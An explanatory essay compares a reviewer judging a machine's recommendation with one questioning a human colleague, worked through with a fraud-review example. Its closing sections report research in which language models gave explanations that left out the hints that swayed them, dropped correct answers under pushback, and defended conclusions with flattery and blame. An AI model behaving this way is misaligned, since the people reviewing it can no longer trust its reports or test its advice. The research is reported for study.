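# Reviewing a machine's recommendation compared with questioning a human colleague's

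## What a reviewer does with a recommendation

In many kinds of work, a recommender judges a case and a reviewer decides whether to accept that judgment. For example, a junior doctor proposes a diagnosis and a consultant confirms or changes it, or a loan officer recommends refusing an application and a manager signs off on the refusal. The reviewer is a person, but the recommender may be a colleague or, increasingly, a computer model. Psychologists who study advice call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, applies the idea to machines that advise a person, who still makes the decision and holds ultimate responsibility for it.

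For example, an online shop receives an order for a $900 laptop, to be sent to an address the card's owner has never used. A fraud analyst or a model advises blocking the payment, and a reviewer must decide whether to do so. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the shop loses the laptop and has to return the money. If the reviewer blocks an honest payment, the customer may shop elsewhere from then on.

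*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant whose fraud model scores every transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score under 500, about 82% of them, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts review most of the rest. They see the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's computer and the card's history, and they can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst.

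### When review helps

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, such as advice to block an honest customer. A reviewer can also fail by rejecting a correct one, which is a false override. For example, the reviewer might reject advice to block a laptop order placed with a stolen card, and the laptop ships. When the recommender is an AI system, researchers usually call these failures over-reliance and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) define in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. It is easy to avoid one failure by committing the other, since a reviewer who accepts every recommendation never makes a false override but also accepts every wrong recommendation.

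For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows how the two failures net out. Let p be the probability that the recommender is right, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final decision is right if the recommender was right and the reviewer left the advice alone, which has probability p(1 − f), or if the recommender was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which has probability (1 − p)d. So:

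accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Without any review, accuracy would be p. Subtracting p from the formula leaves d(1 − p) − fp, so review improves accuracy only when

d(1 − p) > fp

Suppose the reviewer catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one correct recommendation in twenty (f = 0.05).

| Per 1,000 cases | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 |
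| Errors the reviewer catches | 100 | 25 |
| Correct recommendations the reviewer overrides | 40 | 47.5 |
| Accuracy after review | 0.86 | 0.9275 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but raises accuracy by six points in the first and lowers it by more than two in the second, because a better recommender leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct calls to overturn. Review raises accuracy only when d/f > p/(1 − p), meaning that the ratio of the catch rate to the false-override rate exceeds the odds that the recommender is right. This reviewer's ratio is 10. The odds are 4 to 1 at p = 0.80, 10 to 1 at a p of about 0.91, and 19 to 1 at p = 0.95. When p is above about 0.91, the shop would get more decisions right by dropping the review, or by telling the reviewer to override only in the clearest cases, if that lowers f enough.

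Doubt alone does little to improve decisions. If a reviewer overrides at random, the share of wrong recommendations they override (d) equals the share of right ones they override (f), and review helps only if the recommender is wrong more often than right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will probably raise both d and f, and with a good recommender, d has to rise several times as much as f for the added scepticism to help.

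The formula assumes there are only two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. But a doctor who rightly distrusts a diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formula also treats d and f as fixed, but a reviewer who encounters one error in fifty cases may well search less carefully than one who encounters ten.

Reviewers can end up much less accurate than the model alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in real listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with a verdict from GPT-5.1, a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict caught 43.8% of its errors but also went against about 32% of its correct verdicts.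 Their accuracy was 61.8%, 13 percentage points below the model's. The participants were not professional appraisers, and they saw the verdict while still forming their own view, so some of the overrides were probably guesses rather than considered rejections.

Another group in the same experiment also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. They were more accurate (66.9%) but caught fewer of the model's errors (35.4%). Their accuracy rose mostly because they agreed more often with the model, which was right three times in four. A rise in accuracy after review is therefore poor evidence that reviewers have become better at spotting mistakes.

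*Man and machine* (2026) recounts a similar result from research on the courts. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who received an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people without them, but did significantly worse than the algorithm.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

Accuracy gives equal weight to letting a fraudulent payment through and blocking an honest one, although the first is worse for a shop. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the loss from letting a fraudulent payment through at three times its value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They set the expected loss from blocking an honest payment at 0.8 times its value.

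If the reviewer from the table sees only recommendations to block, and all payments are the same size, each error caught saves 0.8 of a payment and each false override costs 3 payments. At p = 0.80, the reviewer gains 0.08 of a payment per case from catches and loses 0.12 from false overrides, so the review loses the shop 0.04 of a payment per case even though it makes decisions more accurate. For recommendations to allow a payment, the weights are swapped, and the same reviewer is worth having even at p = 0.95.

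Amarasinghe and colleagues found this gap between accuracy and money in an experiment with three professional fraud analysts. When the analysts saw the model's score as well as the transaction data, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%. The revenue lost through wrong decisions went from 9.5% to 8.9% of what perfect decisions would have earned, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With the score, the analysts blocked fewer honest customers but still caught just under half of the fraud. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so approving them all would have been about 85% accurate, more accurate than the analysts were with or without the score.

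All of this assumes that somebody knows d and f, which is often not true in fraud work. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, points out that the true outcome tends to arrive late, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks (reversals of a card payment after the owner complains), and that past decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. If a reviewer lets a stolen card through, the owner will usually complain, but a blocked payment produces no chargeback whether it was honest or not, so a shop can easily underestimate how many good customers it turns away. Deng's proposal relies on auditing a random sample of cases, which takes up the same reviewers' time.

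### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, so that its errors go uncaught. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits the phrase to Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who introduced it in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, and other colleagues distinguished two kinds of resulting mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the model gives a stolen card a low score and nobody looks further. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the reviewer follows the model's recommendation to block although the account shows that the customer moved house last month.

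In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six unannounced events.

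The students with the aid underrated its reliability, estimating it at about 81% on average when it was 94%. They still handled more events correctly in total than the students without it, 88.67 against 83.68. The aid was worth having on balance, even though it made people worse at the events where only their own checking could help.

The same failure can affect a whole institution. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training cannot prevent it.

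Still, a missed error does not prove that the reviewer relied on the machine. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It reduced some readers' errors and increased others', and the increase could occur even among readers who mistrusted the tool. One explanation they offer is that false marks take time to dismiss. A reader who dismisses them has less time to search the rest of the image, and may miss a cancer without having relied on the software.

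Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good human advice, especially after seeing the machine err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl had already reviewed 20 studies of forecasts, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and shown that statistical methods beat human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies found an average advantage of 10% for the statistical methods. Yet people often still chose the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed part of this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Other experiments have found that laypeople give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) contrasts this result,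 known as algorithm appreciation, with aversion.

These terms refer to machines, but the formula also applies to colleagues. Accepting a colleague's mistake or dismissing their good advice has the same effect on accuracy as doing so with a machine's recommendation.

### How reviewers behave and how they should

Experimenters can test whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's by counting how often people switch to the advice, or by measuring how far they shift their own estimates towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates such measures from the harder problem of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether people should have followed the advice. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See make a related distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. They judge trust by its calibration,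 meaning how closely it matches what the machine can do.

An override rate alone can't establish whether judges were right to override a tool. In one study that *Man and machine* covers, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but the other 30% could be correct overrides or mistaken ones. Another study found that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm, which suggests that some overrides rest on knowledge of the case. In sentencing, however, race was among the factors that predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, which looks more like bias than insight.

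Even if the fraud analyst and the model are each right 80% of the time, treating their advice alike makes sense only if the reviewer can catch the same share of errors from both while wrongly overriding the same share of correct recommendations. That may not be possible, because the reviewer is in a different position with a colleague than with a model.

The most obvious difference is in questioning, which means asking about the grounds, limits and confidence of a recommendation and using the answers to judge it. A reviewer can check an analyst's claim that there were three chargebacks from the same address last week, and has reason to doubt a recommendation that the analyst admits is a hunch. Questioning can raise d without raising f if the answers differ between good and bad advice. A model can also produce reasons, but they help in this way only if they carry information about whether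 the output is right.

Reviewers may also notice a senior colleague's error and let it stand because objecting risks embarrassment or a soured working relationship, whereas they can overrule a model without offending it.

The value of a second opinion also depends on independence, the degree to which two judgments fail on different cases. If the analyst and the reviewer learned from the same manual, both may treat an unfamiliar address as a sign of theft, and the review then provides no real check. A model trained on the reviewer's own past decisions could make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

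Somebody must also answer for the result, which means justifying the judgment when others ask and bearing the consequences if it was poor. A reviewer can share this responsibility with a human analyst but not with a model, so when a model makes the recommendation, the responsibility falls on the reviewer, or on whoever built the model or chose to use it.

The recommender's stake is what it stands to lose, in reputation or otherwise, if the recommendation proves wrong. An analyst with a reputation to protect may take more care, which would raise p before the review begins. But if managers remember the frauds that got through and never hear about the customers who left, that analyst may also learn to advise blocking whenever in doubt.

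## What questioning a human colleague can reveal

Suppose the fraud analyst advises blocking the $900 laptop order and gives "suspicious address" as the reason. By questioning the analyst, the reviewer may learn what evidence the analyst used, what the analyst did not check, which innocent explanations the analyst considered, and how sure the analyst is. The reviewer may also learn relevant facts that nobody wrote down, such as a phone call with the customer.

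Courts have relied on this kind of questioning for centuries. In English and American trials, each side may cross-examine the other side's witnesses. Courts also generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that what was said is true. In *The Hearsay Rule*, the Harvard law professor Edmund Morgan (1937) argued that the main reason for excluding hearsay is that the other side could not cross-examine the person who made the statement. Morgan noted that a witness may have perceived an event badly, remembered it wrongly, described it unclearly or lied about it.

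Morgan thought that cross-examination exposes honest faults in perception, memory and narration more often, and more effectively, than it exposes lies, although exposing a lie is its most dramatic use. That makes it a reasonable model for questioning a colleague in a fraud team, where oversights are presumably much more common than lies.

### The four weaknesses in a fraud review

To test perception, the reviewer asks what the analyst looked at. Morgan's example is a witness who says a traffic signal was in the plaintiff's favour. The witness may have seen the colour of the light, noticed whether the lit lamp was at the top or the bottom, or only watched other cars start to move. If the witness went by the colour, it matters whether they are colour-blind. An analyst who calls an address suspicious may have found earlier fraud there, or may only have noticed that it was new. If the analyst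 never opened the account history, the reviewer can open it and may find that the customer moved house last month. The reviewer can also ask whether the analyst considered that the laptop might be a gift, and what evidence counted against that.

Memory matters because analysts decide many cases and may confuse them. Morgan would have a cross-examiner ask how much of an account is remembered and how much is reconstructed. But an analyst may also remember facts that are not in the file, such as a courier's complaint about the same address.

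Second-hand facts are harder to test. If the analyst is repeating what someone in customer service said, the analyst's answers can only establish what that person said. To find out whether it was true, the reviewer would have to ask customer service. Morgan called the person in the witness chair a mere "conduit" in such cases, because the real witness is somebody else.

The testimony of two firearms experts in the Sacco and Vanzetti murder case shows how an expert's wording can leave the meaning unclear. Captain Van Amberg testified that he believed rust had caused some pitting in the barrel of Sacco's pistol. Under cross-examination he explained that "I believe" marked a slight reservation, because he had also seen pitting that came from flaws in the metal. Captain Proctor testified that the fatal bullet was "consistent with being fired by that pistol". After the trial, he swore that he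 had never found evidence that convinced him it came from Sacco's pistol, and that he would have said so if anyone had asked him directly. A fraud analyst who describes an order as "consistent with fraud" may mean as little as Proctor did, and the reviewer will find out only by asking whether anything positively points to fraud.

Lawyers disagree about whether sincerity is a separate weakness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, a memorandum for the drafters of the US federal rules, treats it as part of the other three, since false testimony is about equally unreliable whether the witness is lying or honestly mistaken. A reviewer who checks the account history will discover the error either way. The difference matters more when the reviewer has only the analyst's word and can't check it.

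The memorandum also suggests that people give better explanations when they know questions will follow. An analyst who expects to be asked about the account history may well read it before making a recommendation, which would prevent some errors before the review starts.

None of this proves that questioning works. The committee's notes in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) call it a "belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes faulty testimony.

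### When an answer is evidence

Suppose the analyst's recommendations are right 80% of the time. When the reviewer asks for the reasons behind a recommendation, the analyst hesitates on 60% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the right ones. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Per 1,000 calls | Analyst hesitates | Analyst does not hesitate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right calls | 160 | 640 |
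| Wrong calls | 120 | 80 |
| Share that are right | 57% | 89% |

Hesitation therefore lowers the probability that the call is right from 80% to about 57%, and its absence raises it to about 89%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to write in odds:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | call is right) / P(answer | call is wrong)

Before any questions, the odds are 4 to 1 that the colleague's call is right. Colleagues hesitate a third as often on right calls as on wrong ones (0.2/0.6), so hesitation cuts the odds to 4 to 3. They answer without hesitating twice as often on right calls (0.8/0.4), which raises the odds to 8 to 1.

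An answer is informative only if the analyst tends to answer differently when a call is right than when it is wrong. If the analyst says "the pattern looked off" about every blocked order, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reviewer has learned nothing, however reasonable the answer sounds. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a call was right if the analyst can explain mistakes just as fluently.

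Even an informative answer may not justify an override. In this example, a hesitant call is still more likely to be right than wrong. A reviewer who rejected every hesitant call would catch 60% of errors but wrongly override 20% of correct calls, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%. The reviewer would do better to treat hesitation as a reason to look further.

The costs of the two errors can change this. Suppose the analyst hesitates over advice to allow a payment, with the same hesitation rates as above. With the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, allowing the payment would lose 1.29 times its value on average (43% of 3), and blocking it would lose 0.46 times its value (57% of 0.8), so the reviewer should block it. If the analyst hesitates over advice to block, the reviewer should leave the block in place, because the analyst is probably right and allowing fraud is the more expensive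 mistake.

A second question can help more than the first. Suppose the analyst failed to open the account history on 50% of wrong calls and 10% of right ones. If the analyst hesitates and then admits to not having opened it, the odds that the call is right fall from 4:3 to about 4:15, or a 21% chance. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among right calls and among wrong calls alike, analysts who skipped the history hesitate no more often than those who opened it. In practice they probably do hesitate more often, so the true figure would be somewhat higher than 21%.

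Real reviewers rarely know these rates. The rates also depend on who is asking, since an analyst who is nervous about a senior reviewer may hesitate over good calls too.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking a colleague "why did you decide that?" assumes that the colleague knows. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often do not. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 passersby in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. A study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a bias towards the right.

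In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Pairs such as "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the rate of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but for some products far more students said this than the pairs could have influenced.

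People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent as more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike the teacher, when their dislike had lowered their ratings of the features. A fraud analyst could similarly distrust an order for some other reason, find the address suspicious as a result, and then blame the address for the distrust.

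Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. On this view, people are accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. An analyst influenced by an earlier fraud at the same address could probably report that influence, but would be less likely to report the effect of having just seen three fraudulent orders in a row. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often ordinary explanations fail. In their defence, they were bad at predicting which influences would matter, and participants not only missed real influences but often named factors that had no effect.

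*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* is a large recent challenge to this view. Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they estimated from the choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies. Between 35% and 47% of participants also correctly identified the overall method they had used to combine the attributes, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. For the housing choices, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86.

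Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for describing the person's weights accurately. The observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. This suggests that a reviewer can learn something from asking an analyst that they would not learn from studying the analyst's past decisions.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had shown participants, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not test whether participants would notice an influence like an item's position on a table. So an analyst can probably say whether the delivery address mattered more than the price, but may be unaware of an influence that nobody would think to list.

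### Explaining a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested explanations more directly. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

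Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including trials where they said only afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features found only on the face they had rejected. Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices, so a reviewer could not have used these qualities to tell true accounts from false ones.

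The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

One objection is that people noticed the swaps but kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found evidence for it in two computer-based experiments with 64 people. Participants' pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, even in trials where they said nothing about it. After the experiment, participants tried to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs. From their answers, Grassi and colleagues estimated that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. Some thought they had pressed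 the wrong key, and others assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

That estimate depends heavily on the pictures. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs of varied scenes, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces like those in the original study. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which face it involved. But Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, reports that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter has told them to look for it. Probably some swaps are noticed and forgotten while others are missed, and the original study probably overstated how often people fail to notice.

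The covert-detection reply suggests that people know their own choices better than Johansson and colleagues thought, but it does little to reassure a reviewer, because the explanations were still false. In the experiment with colour photographs, ten participants never reported a swap while it was happening, and eight of them later said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them. An analyst who is shown the wrong case file and asked to defend the decision might do the same out of politeness or confusion.

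How the questioner asks seems to matter too. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students, but added a long interview after one of the swapped choices. The interviewer gave the student the photograph face down and asked them to go back over the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions like "what did you look at first?" and "what happened after this?", but never "why". The students detected 80% of these swaps, either when they turned the photograph over or in later questioning, compared with 33% without the interview.

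This result should be treated with caution. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and could have influenced the students, although the researchers argued that the interviewer never suggested what the chosen face looked like and that transcripts could confirm this. The students also spent much longer recalling the faces, so they may have remembered the picture better rather than gained insight into their reasons. The interviews took 17 to 45 minutes for choices that took about three seconds, which is far too long for reviewing most payments. A reviewer can still use the same order of questions, asking what the analyst looked at before asking them to defend the decision.

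### Confidence and honesty

A colleague's answer to "How sure are you?" is sometimes informative. Morris and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence in a choice tracked its quality. Grassi and colleagues found that participants were more likely to speak up about a swap when they had been confident in their original choice.

Confidence can vary far less than accuracy. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, asked 118 doctors to diagnose easier and harder written cases. The doctors were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A colleague who relied on these ratings would have had little warning that the doctors were doing so badly on the harder cases. Confidence is probably a better guide to accuracy in everyday work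 than in deliberately difficult cases, but difficult cases are also where a reviewer most needs a warning.

A reviewer can make better use of a colleague's stated confidence by learning how often that colleague is right at that level of confidence. If an analyst says "90% sure" about many payments and is right about nine in ten of them, the number is useful, unless the analyst says 90% about everything, in which case it adds nothing to their overall record. The reviewer needs to know how the cases turned out to check this, which is difficult for blocked payments.

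Watching a colleague for signs of lying works even less well. The *Preliminary Note on Hearsay* cites judges and scholars who agreed that a witness's demeanour was important but struggled to describe what to look for. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They identified 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of truths for lies.

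Those figures mean that people suspect dishonesty only about 1.2 times as often when they hear a lie as when they hear the truth. If one in ten of an analyst's answers were a lie, a reviewer's feeling that the analyst was lying would raise the probability from 10% to about 12%. Colleagues who know each other well might do somewhat better, but a reviewer who acted on such a weak hunch would mostly be doubting honest people. If the analyst claims to have phoned the customer, the phone log is much better evidence than the analyst's expression.

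### Which questions to ask

Given these findings, questions about evidence and procedure are the most reliable, because the reviewer can check the answers. "Did you open the account history?" has a definite answer, which the system may have recorded. "Have you seen this address before?" may lead to earlier cases that the reviewer can read. If the analyst misremembers or lies, checking will usually expose it. The answers also tend to differ between good and bad calls, because skipping a relevant check makes an error more likely.

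Asking about alternatives can improve the decision even if the analyst's account of their own thinking is inaccurate. An analyst may be wrong about having considered whether the laptop was a gift, but the reviewer can still look for a gift message.

Answers to questions about motives and mental steps are the least reliable, at least as a record of what happened in the analyst's head. An analyst who is asked whether the customer's name influenced the decision will probably say no and believe it, whether or not it did. The shop would learn more by comparing the analyst's decisions on similar orders under different names.

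However, a reason can support a decision without having caused it. Suppose the analyst disliked the order at first glance, then looked for a justification and found three chargebacks from the same address. "I blocked it because of the chargebacks" would be a poor account of the analyst's thinking, but the chargebacks would still be good evidence of fraud. To decide on this payment, the reviewer needs to know whether the chargebacks happened, whether they involved the same people, and whether the analyst ignored evidence that the order was legitimate. The cause of the analyst's judgment matters more for later payments, which may give the same first impression without any chargebacks to support it.

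## What questioning a model can reveal

If a language model, instead of an analyst, recommends blocking the $900 laptop order, the reviewer can ask it the same questions and get fluent answers within seconds. Like a colleague's answers, the model's are useful only if they tend to differ depending on whether the recommendation is right.

Some questions are easier to settle with a model. An analyst may have forgotten whether they opened the account history, but the shop's software can record exactly which files it passed to the model. But a model is unlikely to have information that nobody wrote down, such as what a customer said on the phone. Models sometimes make up facts, so the reviewer still has to look up any chargebacks that appear in an answer. Which parts of the file affected the recommendation is the hardest thing to find out.

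### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x stands for the order file, the model's recommendation a is a draw from the distribution P(a | x). When the reviewer asks a question q, such as "Why block it?", the explanation e is a draw from

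P(e | x, a, q)

The explanation therefore depends on the file, the recommendation and the question, but it need not describe the calculation that led to the recommendation. Developers train models on human writing and on ratings of their answers. Both can lead a model to give a sensible reason for blocking an order, whether or not that reason influenced the recommendation. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them.

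The explanation could still be accurate. While writing it, the model reprocesses the earlier text or reuses stored intermediate results, so it has access to some traces of the original calculation. But a reader can't tell from the wording whether the explanation draws on them. If an engineer edited the transcript to show a recommendation to approve the order and then asked for the reasons, the model would often supply some, much like the people in the photograph experiment who explained a choice they had never made.

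Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then draws its recommendation a from P(a | x, r), where x is the input and r is the reasoning text, so the reasoning can influence the recommendation, unlike an explanation written afterward. The reasoning can still omit factors that affected the recommendation, because the recommendation also depends directly on x. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

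### Measuring faithfulness

Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. A highly plausible explanation can still be unfaithful, which may give a reviewer unjustified confidence in a bad recommendation.

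One way to find out what influenced an output is to remove part of the input and see what changes. For the laptop order, the importance of item i in the file could be

importance of i = P(block | whole file) − P(block | file without i)

If the model recommends blocking 90% of the time with the delivery address in the file and 40% of the time without it, the address has an importance of 0.5. An explanation that never mentions the address would leave out a major influence.

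Removing items one at a time can give the wrong answer when they overlap. Suppose the file contains a report that the card was stolen and three earlier chargebacks, and either is enough to make the model recommend blocking. Removing just one changes almost nothing, so both appear unimportant, although removing both would reverse the recommendation. Sun describes a related problem in fact-checking, where the verdict may depend on a name in the claim matching a name in the evidence. Scores for single words miss this, so researchers also score pairs and groups of words.

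In another test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the text that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. The score is the share of these switches in which it does. A model's answers vary between runs, so some switches would have happened without the hint, and a careful test has to correct for them.

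Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some trials, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. These influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence. This closely resembles the result of the stockings study, in which position swayed shoppers but they gave other reasons for their choices.

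Models that reason at length before answering mention the hints they use more often than other models do, but they still leave most of them out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and a solution hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more complete one.

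If a model discloses an influence on its recommendation 25% of the time, an explanation that omits the influence is only weak evidence that it had no effect. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 50% chance that a senior analyst's note in the file swayed the model. If the explanation doesn't mention the note, that chance falls only to about 43%.

Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The researchers chose the hints, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary explanations leave out something important. The rest of an explanation can be true even if it omits the hint. An explanation that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences that nobody thought to test.

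An inaccurate explanation from a model, like one from a colleague, matters less for this order than for later ones. If the recommendation was actually based on the customer's surname, the model will keep blocking people with similar names, and its explanations may not reveal this.

### Changing a right answer and defending a wrong one

Reviewers often test a recommendation by challenging it. Asking an analyst "Are you sure?" is useful if the analyst tends to back down when wrong and stand firm when right. A model can fail this test by changing correct answers when challenged, or by defending incorrect ones.

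In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten language models on seven classification tasks, then challenged each answer without offering new evidence. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%.

This can happen even to a good model. Suppose a fraud model is right on 80% of orders, and a challenge makes it reverse half of its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. Of every 1,000 orders, it keeps 400 of its 800 right recommendations and corrects 100 of its 200 wrong ones. Its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, and the reviewer learns nothing from the reversals. For the challenge to improve accuracy, the model would have to reverse wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones.

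In a later study, *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. The researchers knew the correct answers, and they argued for the right answer when a model was wrong and for a wrong one when it was right. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. These results are less encouraging than they look, because a reviewer who already knows the right answer has little need for the model to correct its answer, while one who is mistaken could easily talk the model into the same mistake and then take its agreement as confirmation.

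The best-known evidence of the opposite failure comes from a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the study tracked 72 consultants and logged 4,339 prompts. In many exchanges, consultants asked for clarification or justification. The researchers classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's responses.

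GPT-4 tended to defend its original conclusion, more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. At first its responses added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, the responses also included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, they combined a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some included an apology for an error but presented it as minor. Others blamed the consultant for not supplying the data.

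The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". It could mislead a reviewer who treats each new argument as new evidence, since the model may be able to argue at the same length for a bad recommendation.

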